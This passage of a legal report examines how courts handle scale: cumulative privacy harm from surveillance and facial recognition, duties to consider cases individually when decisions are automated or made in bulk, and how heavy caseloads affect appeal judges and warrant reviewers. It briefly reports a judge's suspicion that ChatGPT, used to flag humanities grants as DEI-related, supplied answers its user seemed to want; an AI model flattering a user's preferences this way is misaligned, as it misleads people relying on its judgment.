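Suppose 100,000 people a year face a cut-off, and each hearing costs the agency $200 and saves the person an average of $300 in benefits that the agency would otherwise withhold by mistake. The hearings are worth having whether a judge compares the figures for one person, $300 against $200, or for everyone, $30 million against $20 million. But a judge who compares one person's $300 with the agency's total cost of $20 million will never order a hearing.

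The Supreme Court did not make this crude mistake, because its test also includes the risk of error, which a judge can multiply by the number of cases just like a cost. But the test makes it easy for a judge to weigh one claimant against a national budget. *Bridges* has the same pattern, with all the arrests from a deployment on the public side and one man's scan on the private side.

Two cases from different countries do not prove that courts generally add up effects on only one side of the balance. Squires cited *Tigere*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about student loans, in which Lady Hale referred to the impact on the appellant "and others in her position". The police's barrister pointed out that earlier in the same paragraph she had referred only to the person whose rights were infringed. The Court of Appeal sensibly declined to decide a question of principle based on her use of the singular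 or plural.

### When expense was the protection

American judges have been more willing to consider scale in cases about police searches, where they have taken into account how much surveillance used to cost. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and courts usually treat police conduct as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Traditionally, an officer who watched somebody in a public street was not conducting a search.

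In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and followed its movements for 28 days. All nine justices found that this was a search. The majority opinion relied on the physical attachment of the device, but Justice Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones, because long surveillance was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Watching a car around the clock for 28 days would take 84 eight-hour shifts for each officer on watch, and people could reasonably expect the police not to spend that much time on an ordinary suspect. Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority, wrote separately that cheap tracking bypasses some of the usual checks on police power, including limited budgets.

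Alito's reasoning resembles Surden's account of latent structural constraints, but Surden wanted policymakers to replace the lost protection, while Alito was willing to have judges do it.

A majority of the Court took up much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, containing almost 13,000 location points. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search and that the police generally need a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient compared to traditional investigative tools". The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

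In both cases, judges added up many observations of one person, each of which might have been lawful alone, whereas Squires wanted to add up one observation each of many people. Timothy Carpenter had a serious complaint of his own once the judges put his 13,000 location points together, but a pedestrian in Cardiff whom the cameras caught twice does not have one.

The highest court in Massachusetts applied the same approach to number-plate cameras in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police had used data from four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod. The judges thought this revealed too little about the driver's life to count as a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would count as one. The size of the network mattered because a larger one could show more about a single driver, and the number of other drivers it recorded did not decide the case.

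### Intrusions too small to challenge

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* that American privacy law regularly misses small intrusions. They call a use of technology a "nick" if it exposes people a little more but carries a low or negligible risk of immediate harm, and a "chop" if it carries a significant and immediate risk. Doorbell cameras and sensors in watches produce many nicks, but lawmakers and judges concentrate on chops.

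They give three explanations for this:

- Privacy law usually requires harm, and a nick does little at any given moment.
- It readily treats people as having waived their privacy, especially in small matters.
- It looks for harm that follows closely from one particular act, which leaves out the cumulative effect of many acts.

Paragraph 143 of *Bridges* looks like an English example of the last of these.

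Their theory also identifies a problem that multiplication would not reveal. Courts often measure privacy by what people expect, and people who live with cameras come to expect them. In the earlier example, a million scans at 0.01 each did 10,000 units of harm. If the police later scan ten million people, but people are so used to scanning that a court puts the harm of each scan at 0.0005, the total harm would appear to fall by half, to 5,000, even though the police did ten times as much scanning.

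The legal scholar Orin Kerr uses the term "equilibrium adjustment" for the way courts respond to new police tools, strengthening or relaxing protection until they restore the earlier balance. *Carpenter* is a natural example. Hartzog and colleagues think this adjustment cannot work under current American law, because expectations of privacy keep falling while judges try to restore them. They prefer rules about the design of technology, rules that consider groups of people, and outright bans, none of which require one claimant to prove a large personal harm.

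It is hard to test how far people's acceptance of a technology comes from conditioning. They may stop objecting because they feel powerless, or because they have watched the technology for years and found it harmless, and their attitudes alone won't show which. A theory that treats all acceptance as conditioning could also be used to defend almost any long-standing restriction.

### Three million scans a year

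Police scan far more faces now than at the time of *Bridges*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) put the number of people scanned in London alone at more than three million in a year, about six times the South Wales figure for two years. The number of different people is probably lower, since a commuter who passes a camera twice may be counted twice. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls. Together, the figures work out to roughly one arrest for every 3,100 scans.

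Other forces publish their own numbers, which makes a national total hard to state. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 34,400 faces, 11 alerts and three arrests on one day in December 2025. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) covers the Cambridgeshire force's first use of the technology. Local councils have started using it too. Preston and North Tyneside each operate more than 100 facial recognition cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026).

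A court that counted everyone would have to decide whether scanning 3,100 people to arrest one is acceptable. It might well rule for the police, because a scan is brief and some of the offences are serious. But counting everyone would let the court notice a higher figure, such as the roughly 11,500 on that December day in Manchester or a hypothetical 30,000, which it would miss if it looked at only one pedestrian.

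The worst effects fall on a few people. In London that same year, the software wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Officers spoke to six of the ten, for under five minutes each, and arrested none. Ten cases are too few to establish racial bias, but the proportion is a reason to keep checking. Case-by-case law can handle these ten people's complaints more easily than those of the other three million, because each of the ten has a distinct complaint.

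Shaun Thompson had such a complaint. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped him after the software matched him with his brother, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy as a whole. The judges in *Bridges* had suggested that a court might count everyone in a challenge to a general measure like this one. The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The two judges repeated the remark about multiplication but did not rule on whether it applies to a general policy, because the claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion and made no argument about proportionality.

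Squires, who again represented the claimants, argued that the number of innocent people affected was critical. Between September 2024 and May 2025, 130 deployments had scanned about 1.7 million people. His expert estimated that the rules on crime hotspots allowed cameras in 62% or 85% of London, depending on the method. The police put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6%. Holgate and Farbey considered the size of the area largely irrelevant, because how much of a city a policy covers doesn't determine whether the policy is clear. They were right about clarity, but size is more relevant to proportionality, which nobody had asked them to decide.

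Under the police's own policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely the authorising officer is supposed to find it proportionate. The judges cited this as a safeguard. Officers must therefore consider how many people are affected, although the Court of Appeal thought that number added nothing to the weight of Bridges's claim. But the policy also requires officers to assume that people expect less privacy on a busy central London street than in a quiet suburban park, so each person's privacy counts for less in the places where the cameras scan the most people.

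The judges also reasoned that adding certain names to a watchlist would not increase the intrusion on innocent people, as long as the list could already locate somebody. The evidence in their judgment makes this doubtful. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, about one innocent face in 60,000 triggered a false match against a list of 1,000 names, compared with one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. London's lists averaged 15,537 names, while those in *Bridges* had between 400 and 800. The Metropolitan Police has since adopted a stricter matching threshold and records far fewer false alerts than the tests would predict, but a longer list still creates more chances of a false match for each passer-by.

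Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court also left open whether the scanning was necessary and whether the policy was suitable for permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. The police have tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, where more than 470,000 people passed them in six months and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but comparing one area with its own past cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) listed reports in October that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers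 on Oxford Street in December.

Permanent cameras could produce a different kind of claim. A shop assistant who passes the same camera twice a day on 230 working days is scanned 460 times a year. She could complain about all of those scans without mentioning anybody else, so the remark about multiplication would not obviously defeat her, and her argument would resemble the ones in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. It would be weaker than Carpenter's if the software deleted her data after every scan, because nobody would have a record of her movements. If a police force kept the data, it would have a record of when she came and went every working day.

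## Legal duties to consider each case, and decisions made in bulk

Someone who applies to an authority for something, or who is about to lose it, can often demand that the authority look at their particular facts before it decides. This duty takes different forms in different legal systems, and software that decides in bulk makes every form of it harder to fulfil.

### A policy that leaves room for exceptions

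English law lets officials who have a discretion decide by policy, but they may not refuse to consider exceptions. Lawyers call such a refusal *fettering* the discretion. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a government department could give grants towards industrial equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. Lord Reid reasoned that a ministry with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy so precise that people could call it a rule. He saw no objection, provided the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

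The doctrine already allowed for large numbers of cases. According to *Fettering and exception making* (2017), a guide by the legal charity CASCAIDr, courts accept that administration would become unworkable if officials examined every case from scratch, but an authority with a discretion "must never say 'Never'". The Court of Appeal has since restated the principle, according to the law firm Capsticks' *Discretion restated*. Officials must at least be willing to consider any factor and whatever an applicant wishes to say. In that case the High Court had found fettering but refused a remedy, because the result would very likely have been much the same anyway. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal, so even an applicant with poor prospects may be able to insist on a proper decision.

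If a program applied the £25 limit, its form would have fields for the item, the price and the date of purchase, and no field for British Oxygen's argument that it bought cheap items in enormous numbers. A designer who foresaw the argument could add one, but the exceptions that matter most here are the ones nobody foresaw. A clerk can be just as rigid as a program, though an applicant can at least write to the clerk.

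An authority could fix this by adding a text box where people can explain what is unusual about their case, and having an official with the power to depart from the policy read the answers. A language model could read the answers first and pass on only the unusual cases. This would save officials a lot of time, but the model would then be deciding what counts as something new.

None of this applies where the law leaves no discretion. If a statute fixes a fee at £50, a program that charges everyone £50 does not fetter any discretion.

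### A letter that nobody decided to send

The rule against fettering assumes that somebody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of Australia's Federal Court, Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington, had to decide whether anyone had made one. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, roughly $335,000 of it interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After telephone conversations, a tax officer named Celantano keyed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent a letter that Celantano had not read. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, about $318,000 less than the latest statement of account, and described the sum as including interest. Pintarich paid it on the agreed day. In 2016 the office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest.

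Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest and that the office could not decide the same thing twice. All three judges agreed with his reading of the letter, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that a valid decision has two elements and that the first is a mental process, according to *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW. The tax office reads the ruling as requiring a decision-maker to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then communicate it, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. Celantano had communicated a conclusion he never reached, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

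Kerr dissented, writing that a person can make a decision without explicit mental engagement and can make one that does not match their intentions. He also thought automated systems were already challenging the expectation that there is a human mind behind every decision.

Kerr seems to have the better argument. In *Pintarich*, the requirement that somebody think about a case let the tax office disown its own letter, even though such a requirement sounds like a protection for the citizen. Celantano testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around". If an authority can disown any letter that nobody thought about, people can rely on its letters less as it automates more of them. The test could also hurt the authority, because an applicant refused by a program could argue that nobody has decided the application yet. Some Australian statutes, including the social security law behind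 the benefit cancellations in a later section, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

### Where legislatures draw the line

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an official act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a *margin of assessment*, meaning room to judge whether a vague statutory term fits the facts. In this report's terms, machines may apply rules, but people must exercise discretion and apply many standards. The limit is clear, but a legislature that wants to automate more can rewrite a standard as a rule. People with unusual circumstances then lose both the standard's flexibility and the official who would have considered their case.

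German law also requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the automatic procedure would miss. This duty seems similar to the one Lord Reid described. Tax returns have a free-text field for this purpose. A taxpayer who uses it to explain why the return needs an official's attention takes the return out of the fully automatic process.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

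In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap left by the word "solely", which a company could try to evade by having a clerk press a button. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a person sign off at the end does not settle whether the decision was automated.

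A British visa tool, withdrawn in 2020, shows the difficulty of judging how strongly a tool influences a decision. It rated applications red, amber or green. An official decided each one and was free to approve or refuse it, but approving a red application took more time than refusing it and had to be justified to somebody more senior. Daly uses the tool as an example in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* and argues that over-reliance on automation removes the context-sensitive discretion on which the legitimacy of government decisions depends.

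In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the change.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most significant automated decisions, under provisions that took effect in February 2026. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they would usually apply to decisions about disability benefits. A decision counts as automated if no person had a meaningful involvement in it, which should include decisions that a clerk approves just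 by pressing a button.

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and, like the original, covers matters such as jobs, loans and housing. People who get an adverse result can correct wrong data and ask for human review, though the law makes some allowance for what is practicable.

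Under the British and Colorado laws, a person reviews a case mainly when someone asks. This is far cheaper than reviewing every case, but people who don't know they can ask, or are afraid to, get a decision that no person has reviewed.

### Student records and a crime database

American courts have had to deal with bulk decisions more directly because the federal government made three very large ones in the spring of 2025.

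Homeland Security keeps foreign students' records in a database called SEVIS. By terminating a record, it tells the student's university that the student has lost legal status. In March 2026, in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, Judge Sooknanan set out the grounds on which a student can lose that status. A criminal record counts only if it includes a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Other grounds include unauthorised work and giving the government false information. American administrative law also requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its actions.

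Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, described the operation under questioning from Judge Ana Reyes. According to the transcript of *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, his staff ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through the National Crime Information Center, a police database. They got more than 16,000 hits and reduced them to just over 6,400 by checking that each hit concerned the right person. The work took 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, two to three weeks. The American Institute of Physics's *Student Criminal Alien Initiative* points out that the database includes minor infractions and cases that prosecutors dropped or never filed. The database also includes missing persons.

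If the employees worked full time on the hits and did nothing else, they had between three and nine minutes for each, not counting the contractors' time. The later steps were much faster. Late on 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students. The next afternoon the department answered with two groups. It asked Homeland Security to terminate the records of students whose visas had expired, and for those with valid visas it asked only how to prioritise revoking them. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security division chief asked for the termination of everyone on the list. That is about 1.2 seconds per student. (Judge Jeffrey White, whose ruling in a related case Reason reported, attributed the fifteen minutes to the State Department, but the emails that Reyes went through put them at Homeland Security.)

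Watson said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case. They did look at each charge and its outcome, and the government later found only 23 false matches, well under 1% of the 6,400. But nobody seems to have asked whether each student had done anything that ends a student's status. Akshar Patel, the plaintiff, had been pulled over for speeding and cited for reckless driving, and his record included the words "case dismissed". Mansi Reddy Bushireddy had faced a shoplifting charge, which the government's own spreadsheet listed as "DISMISSED".

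Sooknanan held that terminating Bushireddy's record was arbitrary and capricious, the American term for a decision without an adequate basis in law or evidence. She did not need to decide whether the Constitution entitled Bushireddy to a hearing. The legal test was close to a rule, and a short program that looked for convictions for violent crimes would not have flagged either student. The problem was that the people in charge had substituted a simpler question for the legal one, not that software had replaced people. The student visa office itself started about six terminations in 2024 and about 5,500 between January and early May 2025.

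The government restored the records after judges around the country began ordering it to, and then argued that the lawsuits had become moot. Courts have almost unanimously rejected that argument, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026) when it ruled for another student in July. In South Dakota, the government abandoned an appeal in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Saxena v. Noem*. A federal court there ruled for an Indian PhD graduate in June 2026 because the government could not identify a regulation authorising the termination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) reports that a broader challenge by a higher education group is going ahead in Boston.

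The mass terminations have not resumed, but the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after encounters with the police, according to AIP's *Developments following reactivations*. The department apparently did not reverse the revocations from the database run. A student with a restored record and a revoked visa can stay and study, but may not be able to return after visiting a sick parent abroad. Sooknanan also noted that only students who could afford to sue had told their stories in court.

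### Parole for half a million people

Immigration law lets the government admit people temporarily for urgent humanitarian reasons or a significant public benefit, but "only on a case-by-case basis". This permission is called *parole* and is unrelated to release from prison. Roughly 530,000 Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans had arrived under one parole programme. In March 2025, Homeland Security published a single notice that ended parole for everyone in the programme who still had it, effective 30 days later.

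Judge Indira Talwani in Boston blocked the notice in April. She reasoned that if the government had to grant parole case by case, it also had to end it early case by case. The Supreme Court suspended her order on 30 May without giving reasons, which allowed the terminations to go ahead. Two justices dissented. In September the federal appeals court in Boston sided with the government, finding that the phrase "case-by-case" applied to granting parole but not to ending it. The appeals court was ruling on temporary relief, so it decided only who was likely to win.

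The result seems odd at first sight, because people who have given up a home and moved have more to lose than people who are still applying, yet they get less individual attention. Under *Mathews*, having more to lose would seem to favor more individual attention.

But the government has a serious argument that it need not consider each case when its reason for acting applies equally to everyone. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear property owners before charging each of them for paving a street, because the charge depended on how much each property gained. In 1915 it held that Colorado did not have to hear every owner before raising the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, because the increase applied to everyone for the same reason and did not depend on any owner's particular facts. Similarly, if the government ends a whole programme because it no longer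 wants one, reading 530,000 files would not change that reason. Whether Congress meant this statute to allow that is a separate question. The students' case was different because the government ended their status over something it believed about each of them.

### Grants and a chatbot

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, normally awards a grant after outside experts, its staff and an advisory council have assessed the application. A senior official could remember the agency terminating only a couple of grants in about two decades, each because the recipient had broken the terms. In early April 2025, the agency's grantees received more than 1,400 termination notices within three days.

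In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed how this happened. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for a new cost-cutting office called DOGE, wanted to cancel grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's staff had already rated each grant's connection to DEI. For grants the staff considered unrelated, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description in the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

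The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know about the chatbot. He wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their money, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. She found that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Her judgment does not rest on the grantees' further complaint that nobody considered their grants individually, but her order leaves the agency free to act in future on "lawful and individualized grounds". The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency has begun to restore the grants.

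Deciding in bulk can save an authority a great deal of work, but it also makes it easier for a court to undo all the decisions at once. The government argued that the grantees could not sue as a group because the court would have to examine whether each project really involved DEI. McMahon called this specious. She found that once a grant was labeled DEI, it was marked for termination whether or not the label was right, so there was nothing individual to examine. One judgment therefore covered all the grantees. The students, by contrast, mostly sued one at a time or in small groups, and a single lawyer in *Patel* had about 125 of them as clients.

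### What counts as considering a case

When courts and legislatures demand individual consideration, they mean at least four things: a person who decides, enough time to decide, reasons for the decision, and a real chance of a different outcome.

Human involvement is clearly not enough to ensure that each case is considered, since people made the crucial choices about both the student records and the grants. Whether the law requires a person at all varies by jurisdiction. German law requires one wherever there is discretion, the *Pintarich* majority required a mental process, and British law mostly provides a person on request.

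None of these courts has set a minimum time for considering a case. Reyes treated the fifteen minutes as evidence that nobody had thought about Patel. That is surely right for a list of 735 names, but an official can decide a clear case properly in one minute, and Bushireddy's row in the spreadsheet would have taken a few seconds to read.

A specific written reason used to be better evidence that someone had considered a case, because writing it took some attention to the file. ChatGPT can now produce one with almost no human effort, so a tailored reason proves little. It gave a separate explanation for each grant it assessed, including the one about plastics, and McMahon suspected that it was simply supplying what Fox seemed to want.

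The core of the duty seems to be the chance of a different outcome. This can be tested by changing a legally relevant fact and seeing whether the result changes. Bushireddy's result was the same after a dismissal as it would have been after a conviction for armed robbery, so the facts of her case played no part in it. Software is easier to test this way than officials are, because anyone with access can rerun the same file with one fact changed.

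However, a program can pass this test for every fact on the form and still have no way to receive a fact the form omits, such as that a child cannot breathe. For decisions that involve discretion, the duty therefore also requires a way to raise something new, and a person or system with the power to act on it. Today that is usually a person, and the section on experiments covers how often such people depart from the machine's decision. No particular rate of departures is correct, but if 100,000 people used the text box and none of them got a different result, a court would have good reason to ask whether anyone had considered what they wrote.

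## What heavy caseloads do to human reviewers

When reviewers have too many cases, the backlog is easy to see, but a hurried decision can look just like a careful one. Two sets of American records make the hurry easier to detect. One covers a sudden rise in work that affected some appeal courts much more than others. The other comes from a warrant system that records, to the second, when a judge opens and decides each application.

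### A flood of immigration appeals

Some judges suspected the effect long before anyone tested it. Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge, wrote in 1996 that heavy caseloads had made appeal courts defer more to trial judges, and another appeal judge, John Gibbons, had pointed to a long decline in reversals. But the decline could have had other causes. If more prisoners file weak appeals, for example, the caseload rises and the share of successful appeals falls, even if judges read every page as carefully as before. Posner later wrote that the courts had coped with the growth "relatively painlessly".

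In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) found an event that separates the two explanations. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews immigration judges' decisions. The next month, the board extended to most of its cases a faster procedure that let one member uphold a decision without giving reasons. The board soon doubled its output and upheld more deportations. A larger share of the people who lost went on to the federal appeal courts, so the change shifted work to judges who had no say in it.

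Each federal appeals court, or circuit, covers a region. About three-quarters of the people in the surge had started their cases in two of these regions, the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth (the Pacific states and their neighbors). Both courts' caseloads rose by more than 40%, with the Second Circuit alone receiving about 2,400 extra agency cases a year, but Congress gave neither court any more judgeships.

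Huang excluded the immigration appeals and examined the outcomes of civil appeals, such as contract, discrimination and copyright cases. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the appeal courts, so the surge could not have changed how trial judges handled civil cases. Filings of civil appeals showed no abrupt shift either. If civil appeals began to fail more often only in the two courts that took on the surge, the most likely reason was the extra work.

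From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed the trial court in about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth in about 13%, counting partial reversals and cases sent back. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower, while the rate in the other nine circuits stayed roughly level. The table gives Huang's estimates of the drop, in percentage points, for all civil appeals and for two narrower groups.

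| Civil appeals included | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 3.9 to 4.2 |
| Only those where every party had a lawyer | 4.8 to 5.1 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| As above, without the federal government as a party | 6.0 to 6.7 | 3.6 to 4.0 |

The second row shows that the fall did not come from cases in which people represented themselves, which courts handle differently. The third row addresses the possibility that government lawyers were too busy with immigration work to argue their civil cases properly.

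These are large effects. In the Second Circuit, the number of civil appeals that changed the outcome fell by about 38 per thousand appeals, or more than a third. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because only two of the eleven circuits received the flood of cases and this kind of analysis tends to understate uncertainty when so few groups are affected. But Huang found no other circuit with the same pattern. Eleven circuits make 55 possible pairs, so if such falls had occurred in two circuits at random, the chance of it being these two would be less than 2%.

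### Five empty seats

The Second Circuit had been through a different crisis a few years earlier. Judges retired or died, the Senate stalled on replacing them, and by the spring of 1998 five of the court's thirteen seats were vacant. The chief judge declared a judicial emergency. Each remaining judge had about 60% more work, not counting help from semi-retired and visiting judges. In the second half of 1998 the Senate filled four of the seats.

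Reversals fell while the seats were empty and rose sharply once new judges arrived. The rebound is the most persuasive part of Huang's study because it rules out several other explanations. The departures and the appointments both raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, so politics can't easily explain why reversals first fell and then rose. For legal doctrine to explain the pattern, it would have had to change and then change back within about two years. The neighboring Third Circuit, which had a similar number of judges, showed neither the dip in the 1990s nor the fall during the surge.

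The surge added to the court's cases and the vacancies reduced its number of reviewers, but both had a similar effect on people with civil appeals.

### The same standard with less behind it

Legal standards set how closely appeal judges should examine a trial court's ruling. For example, judges are supposed to decide questions of law afresh but accept findings of fact unless the trial judge clearly got them wrong. Nobody relaxed these standards in 1998 and restored them a few months later, but an appellant's chance of winning could fall while the wording of the opinions stayed the same.

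Huang calls the resulting differences between courts "silent splits". The Supreme Court looks for circuits that openly disagree about the law, so it can miss a split when two circuits recite the same standard but one applies it far more strictly. Litigants apparently did not notice either, since they kept filing civil appeals at much the same rate. Sometimes the stated standard changes too. In 2001 the Second Circuit said it decided mixed questions of law and fact afresh, but by 2005 it was deferring to lower courts on some of them in civil cases. Huang does not show that caseload caused this change.

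The study cannot show what happened inside the courts. Its data do not identify judges, and an appeal court's decisions are partly the work of clerks and staff attorneys. Judges have suggested explanations that don't require anyone to choose to be less careful. Ruggero Aldisert warned that a court may uphold a ruling because a reversal requires a researched opinion, which takes longer. Patricia Wald said that too many appeals failed because a lawyer had not raised a point at the right time, and that time pressure was part of the reason. A judge who rejects an argument on that ground doesn't need to decide whether it was correct.

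Huang also cautions against applying the four-point figure elsewhere. The study covers only civil appeals, its data contain little detail about individual cases, and a different kind of surge might have no effect until it passed some tipping point. The study also does not show that the flooded courts got more cases wrong. An appeal judge's main advantage over a trial judge is time to think, and a judge who loses that time may do better to trust the trial court than to overrule it in a hurry. Forcing an overloaded court to reverse more often could therefore add mistakes. The same would be true of an official with six minutes to check a fairly accurate program. Accepting the program's answer might be sensible, but the person affected would not really have had a second decision.

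### Three minutes for a search warrant

In the United States, police generally need a judge's approval before they search a home. The officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows *probable cause*, a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. Utah moved this process online in 2008. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that officers had previously spent hours travelling to see a judge. Its reporters were among the first to examine how quickly judges approved the electronic applications.

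*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications made between March 2017 and January 2020 and reviewed by nearly 120 judges. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took less than a minute. Those times include producing the warrant.

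The median affidavit was 979 words long, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges are practised readers and can skip standard passages, such as the officer's qualifications. Even so, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed, or did not read in full, at least half of the affidavits they approved. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, 1,863 approvals took a minute or less, and the affidavits were no shorter than usual, with a median length of 1,008 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock, night-time search based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words.

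Another approval took 39 seconds. The officer had apparently filled in the wrong boxes, and the warrant authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without identifying the owner. The mistake was probably harmless, since the officer knew which phone to look for. But warrants are meant to keep people from having to depend on the officer's good faith.

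The study's weakest argument concerns length. Across all approvals, the correlation between an affidavit's word count and the judge's review time was 0.069, which is close to zero. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo treats this as a sign of perfunctory reading. But some recorded reviews lasted more than a day, presumably because a judge opened a file and left it open, and a few extreme values can hide an ordinary relationship. The study's own medians suggest that there is one:

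| Type of crime in the affidavit | Median length (words) | Median review time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Judges spent longer on the types of case with longer affidavits, at a fairly steady pace that is quick but believable for an experienced reader who skips the boilerplate. This pace makes the typical review look better than the correlation does, but it can't explain a review of 2,700 words in 46 seconds.

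### The Utah judiciary's reply

The Utah courts rejected the study's conclusions in a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). They said that they had raised concerns about the method and pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections. The courts said their own data showed that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

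An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 and the median is three. The median is therefore the better guide to what happens to a typical application. De Figueiredo and colleagues also report an average, which was almost 23 minutes for all reviews and fell to nine once they removed 17 extreme cases out of more than 33,000. Utah Public Radio had reported the same pattern for the year from April 2017, when the average was about eight minutes and judges approved nearly 60% of warrants in under three.

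The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to judge, because the statement did not specify the inaccuracies. One known worry is that the software sometimes logged judges out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock and made the review look too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that their version of the data probably would not have shown it. Some reviews certainly look too long, because the clock keeps running when a judge takes a break.

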